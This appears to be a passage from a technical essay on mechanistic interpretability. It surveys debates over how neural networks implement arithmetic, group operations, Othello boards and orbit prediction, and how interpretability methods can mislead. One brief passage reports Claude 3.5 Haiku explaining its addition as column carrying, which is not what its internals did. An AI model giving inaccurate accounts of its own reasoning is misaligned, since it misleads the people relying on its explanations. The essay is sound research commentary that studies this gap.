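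Sutter and colleagues also examined the two numbers the map had isolated. They moved the activations to many points in this two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on the real rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb. There, the singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

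Finally, they removed the two-dimensional space from the model's activations. Accuracy on the sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average, give or take 0.13 points. The model evidently depends very little on this space, although the drop was somewhat larger than the random removals would suggest. Language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop does not prove that the space is unused.

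The case against the carry variable is weaker than the case against the gender rule in one respect. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as one that joins two causally independent directions, but they concede that independence is hard to define inside a network. A carry affects the tens digit, so the two are harder to call independent than gender and verb number, which are unrelated in English grammar. The argument about addition therefore depends on the other amounts, the right angles and the removal test. Even if this variable is false, Llama may represent the carry in some other way, perhaps non-linearly.

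### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 of "interpretability illusions", which also combine two directions. One direction separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and the other is dormant, meaning it affects the output but doesn't vary with the input feature under study. A swap along a direction between the two can use the first to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues considered this unfaithful because it relies on the network's null space, the directions that later layers ignore.

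Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can lie partly in the null space. Suppose a network stores a variable by raising two activations together, but the next layer reads only the second. The first activation is then in the null space, but the network still stores the variable along the direction in which both rise. A swap that moves the first activation therefore would not show that the variable is an illusion. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causation.

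This reply shows that the null space is not a general test of faithfulness. But in the example, the second activation already varies with the variable on ordinary inputs, whereas in the illusions, the direction that affects the output does not vary with it.

Sutter and colleagues treat the illusions as a special case of parasite features. The model may use the direction that separates the inputs for other purposes, and the direction that steers the output may be active on ordinary inputs. A swap can even produce activations that the model sometimes reaches by itself from inputs other than those being tested. Checking for ignored directions or unusual activations could therefore miss a parasite feature.

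### Generalisation as a test

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before it came up for neural networks. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states were allowed, saying that a system implements a computation would mean almost nothing. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also preserve the causal relations among the system's parts. Interchange interventions test such causal relations, but the theorem shows that this requirement is still too weak if any alignment map is allowed.

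Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. They think the choice of maps should follow from what people want computational explanations for, and that generalisation and prediction are the most useful guides. On this view, an account fitted to one set of examples should also make correct predictions about new versions of the task.

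One of the language-model experiments shows the value of this standard. In the tests on random Pythia models, the sentences were new, but many of the names had appeared in the map's training data. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model using entirely different names for training and testing. Even complex maps then failed on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA and the linear one did reasonably well. The researchers tried only one algorithm on this task, so the experiment shows that the test can distinguish a trained network from a random one, but not whether it can distinguish two algorithms in the same trained network.

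Parasite features can pass a test of this kind. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and measured whether it classified them as positive or negative. They trained a map to make the subject's topic, food or entertainment, control the answer. On nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swapping the topic still made the intended answer 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The map for the small circuit is a more extreme case because it works on every possible input.

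Generalisation to new inputs is therefore a reasonable requirement, but meeting it doesn't show that a network uses the variable. For Geiger and colleagues, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the system uses that information. This definition rules out the added gender unit. Removing a supposed variable, as in the addition experiment, tests for use more directly than more successful swaps would.

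Their third condition is that the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose a network follows the two-comparison algorithm except that it treats one particular star and heart as identical, and so gets some answers wrong. By Geiger and colleagues' definition, the network strictly implements a slightly messier algorithm that includes this exception. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if simpler descriptions tend to predict better. The simpler algorithm also lets people say that the network has mistaken the star for the heart. But anybody could have written the simpler algorithm from the task, whereas a researcher would have to study the network to discover the exception.

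## Several algorithms for the same arithmetic

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face, so on a 12-hour clock 8 + 6 gives 2. The mathematics is well understood, so researchers can think of likely algorithms before looking at a trained network's weights. The networks are also small, and researchers can run them on every possible input. Even so, researchers have published several conflicting accounts of how these networks add, and of how similar networks combine other mathematical objects.

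### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. The network memorised these examples early but only began to get new sums right much later, and quite suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it had learned to treat numbers as angles.

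With p numbers on the circle, the number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour is 30 degrees. In this account, the network begins by turning each number into a point on the circle, (cos wa, sin wa). It then combines the two points using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

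sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb.

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score, known as a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest one. The score is

cos(w(a + b)) × cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) × sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This score equals 1 when c is the right answer. Adding a full turn to an angle doesn't change its cosine, so the network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder. At any one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high, but the network adds up the scores from several frequencies, and only the right answer scores high at all of them.

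The evidence for this account included much more than accuracy. The task doesn't require particular frequencies, but the network relied on just five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The formula with these five explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of them from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

### The pizza

The identities above multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Most parts of a network only add their inputs and apply a simple function, so multiplying is awkward for them, though attention can help. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks manage without it. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and, in one of them, fixed the attention so that it always gave both numbers equal weight. The rest of this network could therefore work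 only with the average of the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the last brackets gives a direction, which is half of the angle the network needs. The factor in front of it determines how far the average lies from the centre. To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, which are easy to build from units that compute max(0, x), because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. The score for c is then approximately

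|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. Four sums on a 12-hour clock, all with the answer 8, show the effect:

| Sum | Clock score for 8 | Clock score for 9 | Pizza score for 8 | Pizza score for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
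| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

On the clock, 3 + 5 and 10 + 10 both give 8, but the average of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4 o'clock, while the average of 10 and 10 lies directly opposite, at 10 o'clock. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which gives the pizza algorithm its name. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the clock. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a network with only this circle could not tell 1 + 7, which is 8, from 2 + 8, which is 10.

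Other frequencies arrange the numbers differently, so they can help with the pairs that one circle handles badly. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a network they classified as a clock still got every sum right.

### Telling the two apart

Both networks were perfectly accurate when intact, so Zhong and colleagues needed other measurements. One of them, distance irrelevance, measures how much the correct answer's score still varies among pairs with the same difference. In the table, the pizza's score for 8 depends entirely on the difference, so an ideal pizza would have a distance irrelevance of 0. The pizza network measured 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

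Another measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of the same small change to each of the two points. The effects are identical if the network uses only the points' average, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other's position. The similarity was 99.37% for the pizza network and 33.36% for the clock network.

We can also compare the two formulas by how well they fit. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula might have taken that result as rough confirmation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that on artificial data, each formula explains 81% of the variance in scores produced by the other. It therefore measures how much adding the pizza formula to the clock formula improves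 the fit. The improvement was at most 0.0012 for its own trained networks, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza scores. By this standard, the 95% that Nanda and colleagues measured also looks more like a clock than a pizza.

Zhong and colleagues could move networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm by gradually replacing fixed attention with learned attention, and they suspected that some networks in between were hybrids. The two algorithms don't cover every case, since only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these for later.

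### Clock scores without multiplication

A network can produce the clock's scores without carrying out the clock's steps. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes a network in which each hidden unit computes

max(0, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))

and adds to the score for c in proportion to cos(wc + φ + ψ). The shifts φ and ψ are fixed, random numbers that differ from unit to unit. No unit multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Yet the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. When there are many units, the random shifts average out, leaving a score that depends only on a + b − c, as in the clock. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, however, the sum inside the brackets becomes

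2 × cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ),

which contains the pizza's factor.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that trained networks, including the supposed clocks, do work by adding cosines in this way. They re-examined Zhong and colleagues' released networks, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and looked at each group's values before the max(0, x) step. A clock should already have computed the angle of the sum by this point, so the values should lie on a circle. Instead, in both the clock and the pizza network, they filled a disc like the one formed by the averages. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

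The same pattern appeared across hundreds of newly trained networks. The shifts for the two inputs were usually close to equal, and networks with learned attention were almost the same as those with fixed attention. Only a design that received the two numbers' embeddings side by side, without adding them or passing them through attention, learned unequal shifts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

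Their results cover small networks trained on modular addition, and their proof assumes that each unit adds two cosines, which is only approximately true. The two released networks share a disc, but their scores still differ in how much they depend on a − b. Even so, the shared disc undermines any inference from a network's scores that it multiplies. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, which shows that their scores follow the clock's formula but doesn't show how the networks compute those scores.

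### Combining permutations

The numbers on a clock form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members, where every combination can be undone. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for all finite groups that includes the clock as a special case. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to each member g in such a way that multiplying matrices matches combining members:

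ρ(a) × ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

For a clock, ρ(a) can be a rotation by the angle wa, since doing one rotation after another adds their angles. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

trace of ρ(ab) × ρ(c⁻¹) = trace of ρ(abc⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is highest when the matrix is the one that changes nothing, which happens when c = ab. For rotations, it equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

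A network trained on S₅ seemed to fit this account closely. Its embeddings consisted almost entirely of matrix entries from two representations, and the traces for the same two explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(ab) for both representations from the hidden layer with almost no error. When they removed the larger of these two matrices from that layer, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found similar patterns in seven groups and two network designs.

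### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design on the same task. Nearly every hidden unit responded to cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the object in position 1 to position 3. The researchers concluded that the networks didn't multiply matrices.

Suppose a unit helps to determine whether two rearrangements, done one after the other, move an object from position 1 to position 5. It adds up two numbers:

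| Position in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first rearrangement moves the object from 1 to here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number if the second rearrangement moves the object from here to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the first rearrangement moves the object in position 1 to position 3, and the second moves the object in position 3 to position 5, the sum is 0. If the second instead moves the object in position 4 to position 5, the sum is 2. The unit is then active, which rules out a move from position 1 to position 5. A negative sum would also rule it out, but max(0, x) turns negative sums into 0, so a unit with the opposite signs has to cover those cases. Checking all 25 pairs of starting and final positions is enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

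This account explains much of the evidence for matrix multiplication. Suppose a network scores c by counting how many of the five objects c moves to the same place as ab does. The count is 5 for the right answer, and in general it equals 1 plus the trace of abc⁻¹ in the larger of the two representations that Chughtai and colleagues had found. The network's scores would follow the traces without the network multiplying matrices. Units that respond to these cosets also have activations made up of entries from a few representations, so the embeddings would look like tables of matrices.

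Removing ρ(ab) was also a weaker test than it seemed. Only a weighted sum separates the hidden layer from the scores, so any network that gives the right answers must have information about ab in that layer. Removing this information would seriously damage the network's performance whether or not it had multiplied matrices. There was less direct evidence for the multiplication itself. In the units for the larger representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for 76.7%. Stander and colleagues found evidence of multiplication only in the simplest representation, which assigns each rearrangement either 1 or −1.

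They also tested their account on 128 networks. Deleting the units that did not fit it reduced accuracy in only two. If the account is right, the numbers from the two rearrangements have to cancel, so changing the sign of one should ruin the network and changing both should do no harm. Accuracy was 0% after changing one sign and 100% after changing both. The account also implies that the network depends on whether a sum is zero, and the loss fell when they replaced max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero, with |x|, which does not. They saw no reason why multiplying matrices would lead to this result.

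### Combining the two accounts

These tests were also less decisive than they looked. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction as before.

They found that both accounts were right about individual units but didn't explain how the units worked together. In every network they examined, the units used entries from a single representation and also responded to cosets. Many sets of numbers cancel in the right cases, but some would also nearly cancel in the wrong cases. A network with those numbers would make mistakes, and the coset account doesn't explain how training avoids them.

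Wu and colleagues noticed that the networks used sets of vectors that a representation's matrices map only to one another. For the larger representation in the example, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each unit compares one vector as moved by the first rearrangement with one as moved by the second, and the complete circuit has at least one unit for each of the 25 pairs. This explained why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues had learned this representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The other representation's smallest set has ten vectors, so its circuit needs at least 100 units.

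To check the accounts, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 trained networks. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, while the coset account gave no guarantee for any. They caution that this is not strong evidence against the coset account, because their proofs may have assumed worse cases than necessary. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, and in many of the others they found specific departures from their account, such as missing pairs.

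Theorists have since tried to use the mathematics of training to derive what these networks learn. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) asks whether networks discover the basic representations of any finite group, as they do in modular addition. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same setup as Stander and colleagues, aims to compute before training begins where it will end. Such a prediction doesn't require a trained network, but it can still be wrong, so researchers would have to check it against the weights that training produces.

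### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a modular sum be split into smaller ones. For example, 3 and 5 can be added on a 12-hour clock using their remainders after division by 4 and by 3. Dividing by 4 leaves 3 and 1, which add up to a multiple of 4, so the answer must be 0, 4 or 8. Dividing by 3 leaves 0 and 2, which add up to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Only 8 is in both lists.

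McCracken and colleagues expected networks to use this method when the size of the clock has suitable factors. Early results seemed to support this, because networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the size evenly. But a network often learned only one such frequency, along with others that did not divide the size evenly, and the units for both kinds behaved alike. The method also cannot split a clock with a prime number of hours, such as 59 or 113.

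McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the hypothesis. On a 12-hour clock, a unit with frequency 3 is most active for 0, 4 and 8, which all leave the same remainder when divided by 4. A unit with frequency 5 is most active for 0, a little less for 5 and 7, and less again for 2 and 10. They call a group like this second one an approximate coset. In their algorithm, each frequency raises the scores of a group of possible answers, and the right answer is the one whose score every frequency raises. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently.

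Part of this account follows from its definitions. As McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, any unit that computes a sine or cosine is active on an approximate coset, so finding such units confirms that part but cannot show whether the network multiplies or averages. Their claim about the number of frequencies is more informative. They proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the clock's size should be enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones, and the number in trained networks grew at roughly that rate.

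### False explanations or different levels of detail

On one view of this history, researchers kept finding false explanations. Stander and colleagues reject matrix multiplication as an account of their networks, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say much the same about the clock. Both accounts describe intermediate steps, and a network that never takes those steps does not implement them even at a higher level of abstraction. On this view, the shared algorithm of McCracken and colleagues is true of more networks because it is less specific.

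The other view is that the explanations were incomplete or described different levels. Wu and colleagues kept the main observations of both earlier accounts and added the structure that connected them. McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" only for the strategy of the whole network, whereas earlier researchers had used it for what happens within a single frequency or representation. Under McCracken and colleagues' definition, two networks can share an algorithm even if one averages points and the other multiplies.

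The second view fits most of the observations, but the first fits the disputed steps. The frequencies, representations and cosets have held up in later studies, and researchers could only learn which ones each network used by examining it. The most disputed claims are that networks multiply matrices, or use the trigonometric identities to add angles. Researchers got the idea for these steps from the mathematics of the task, and the early tests mostly measured what came before and after them.

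*Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites the dispute over permutations as an example of how even experts disagree about what a network has learned. It adds that the solution was already well known in all of this work. That is not quite true of the pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues discovered because a trained network did not behave as the clock algorithm would.

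## Rules of thumb in place of a general procedure

The networks that learned modular addition were trained on nothing else, and researchers could describe each with a few formulas. General-purpose language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Addition has a short general procedure that works for numbers of any length, but some researchers looked inside these models and found large collections of partial rules instead, each useful for only some sums. Others have reported similar collections in networks trained on the board game Othello, and have suspected them in a network trained on planetary orbits.

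### Neurons that respond to patterns of numbers

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one component at a time with its activations on a different problem. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operation to the last token, and MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to get the answers right.

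Many of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern. One was most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, when the two numbers were equal, or when the result had a certain remainder. No single neuron of this kind can pick out 158, but their contributions add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers from 140 to 165, and a third those of numbers ending in 8. Then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. McCracken and colleagues described modular addition in much the same way.

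Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. They then set all the neurons of one type to zero. On problems that the rule covered, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than it fell on other problems. Each problem also matched several other rules, which partly explains why accuracy did not fall further. Accuracy dropped much more when they removed neurons from several rules that applied to a problem than when they removed the same number from rules that didn't apply.

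The model's mistakes were harder to explain. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones matched more rule neurons on average, though one might expect them to match fewer. Those neurons added slightly less to the score of the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves, after looking for patterns that people would recognise.

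### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models store the numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. In all three, the activations for a number *a* were close to a weighted combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and

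cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each value of T puts the numbers on a circle. On the circle with T = 10, 36 and 56 share a point because they end in the same digit. They are at different points on the circle with T = 100, and they also differ in the linear term *a*. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix.

To check that GPT-J used this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced the activations for the first number with values that the helix formula gave for another number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the other number's real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the formula's success. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much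 damage as removing the activations altogether.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also argued that the models add with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. The evidence for the middle step is weaker. They suspect that the MLPs combine the helices using trigonometric identities, but say they couldn't isolate this computation. The accounts of modular addition had the same gap at the multiplication step.

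### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. This method has no step for carrying the one, because the estimate determines the tens digit.

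The researchers tested the two paths by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which was still about the right size and ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would have suggested 92. The paths are evidently somewhat separate, but the account does not predict every detail. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

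When asked how it had reached 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums internally without such help. Claude's reply is a task-only hypothesis, and a researcher who followed it might find a carry variable that the model hardly uses, as Sutter and colleagues did in Llama-3.1-8B.

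### Where the accounts of arithmetic agree and conflict

In all three accounts, the model combines partial information about the answer, including its approximate size and its last digit, rather than working column by column. Some of the disagreement may be about how to describe the same neurons. If a neuron's activity rises and falls with a period of 10, Nikankin and colleagues could class it as a rule about last digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could fit it with a wave. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their choice of models can't explain the difference.

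Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the parts as a single algorithm that rotates a helix, whereas Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, with waves as only part of the explanation. Rules about a range of results are harder to describe with waves. A wave with a period of 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65, so a neuron built only from the helix's circles should respond to both. The straight-line part of the helix could weaken one of the peaks, which makes the comparison less clear-cut, but researchers could still measure how much of each neuron's response the waves don't account for. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the important neurons' inputs with fitted waves and lines, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

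The helix also explains addition better than other operations. For integer division and for multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. A model could therefore use something like a clock for addition and other methods for other operations.

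More recently, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the same neurons also handle problems in words or code. They searched three Llama 3 models for neurons that mattered for symbols, Python code and word problems. They then took problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one set of arithmetic neurons. But the neurons come from layers where a probe can already read the answer, so copying their activations may simply have delivered the right answer to the failed run.

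*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and later models may do addition differently.

### Othello

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. A short procedure updates the board by checking each of the eight directions from the new disc and flipping any trapped line to the player's colour. OthelloGPT, a small eight-layer transformer, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being shown the board.

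Researchers can still read the board from the network's activations if their probes look for the right features. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues recall that probes gave different results depending on whether they looked for black and white discs or took account of whose turn it was. Simple probes do well when they look for "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. To see why, suppose the network stores *m*, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and *t*, which is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1. A probe that only computes weighted sums cannot multiply *m* by *t*, so it would miss the colours even though the network stored everything needed to work them out. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because the same test for a legal move then works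 on every turn.

OthelloGPT uses this board to choose its moves. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports changing discs on the board by editing the activations along the probes' directions. Almost all the moves the network then predicted were legal on the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

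None of this shows how a network computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an online report from 2024, found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, tested rules for flipping discs in which a certain number of "mine" discs lie in a given direction, followed by a "yours" disc. The 2024 report could not rule out that the network also had a single compact algorithm, but its best guess was that the separate rules alone computed the board. An account that described only the board would have been right about what OthelloGPT stores and uses, but could have been wrong about how the network computes it.

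Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello networks also rely on the board when they learn something new. Their transformer had trained on 20 million games, and its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. They gave each position in a small set a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and should be able to give different labels to different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A transformer that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

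The trained network had more trouble telling two boards apart if they allowed the same legal moves (0.46) than if they allowed different ones (0.63). It seems to have grouped boards partly by their legal moves, which were all that its original task required. But that training also helped with other questions about the board. After further training to say which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The network had information it could learn to use for this question, even though it didn't generalise from a few labelled boards as someone who thought in terms of positions would.

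### Predicting orbits

The same researchers used planets for a second test. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would go next because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs other kinds of motion:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had simply repeated the planet's last position.

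They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which includes neither the distance nor the second mass. When they gave a simple prediction method the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search recovered the correct law all five times.

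Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had combined separate rules for different cases. The experiment gives good evidence that the transformer did not readily apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had many rules. A search for a short formula always returns a formula, and if the predictions are poor, different samples may well give different ones. The test also measured what the transformer learned from new examples, not the steps it used to predict orbits. The transformer could have predicted orbits by another general procedure that does not involve force.

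Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) explored this possibility in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first noticed that the original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly (a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens with an R² of 0.86), which makes gravity hard to compute because the calculation depends on distance.

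They then trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the positions, and varied how many past positions a network could see. Newton's method needs only two, because over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is relative to the sun. Fitting an ellipse works better with many positions, especially if they are noisy. Probes for the variables of each method gave the following R² values:

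| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues describe the first network as Newtonian and the second, which predicted better, as Keplerian. Their evidence comes only from probes, so the networks may not use the variables the probes found. When the sun's mass and the time step are fixed, as they were here, two positions determine both the whole ellipse and the force. Swapping the supposed force between two runs would be a more direct test. Even so, the result offers an alternative to the picture of many separate rules, since fitting an ellipse is a general method for orbits of this kind.

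Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them. The prompt did not say that these values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor. The test was small and measured only the models' answers, and all three models are now well behind the best ones.

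### When partial rules amount to a procedure

One could object that a large enough collection of rules is itself the general procedure. Every network has a fixed number of parts and handles inputs only up to some limited size, so it would have to carry out even a textbook algorithm as many small operations.

For two-digit addition, the objection has some force. If the estimate of the sum is always less than 5 away from the true value and the last digit is always right, only the correct answer fits both. Together, the two rough-looking paths then give the same answer as column addition for every pair of two-digit numbers, even though no step computes a carry.

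The network's mistakes could reveal the difference. Suppose it answers 63 to 42 + 31. A carrying error cannot explain this, because the sum needs no carry and adding one by mistake would give 83. An estimate that came out 10 too low would explain it. Testing longer numbers would also help. For a sum of around 50 million, the estimate would have to be accurate to one part in ten million, whereas column addition only has to repeat the same step for each digit. However, many language models read a short number as one token and a long number as several, so they might fail on longer numbers for unrelated reasons. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read every digit separately may use other methods.

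Random sums are not the best inputs for this purpose, because an average score over them would barely reflect a weakness on a rare kind of sum. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained to add multi-digit numbers. The model processed the digits in parallel and used different algorithms at different positions. Working out these algorithms let them explain why the model did badly on one rare kind of sum.

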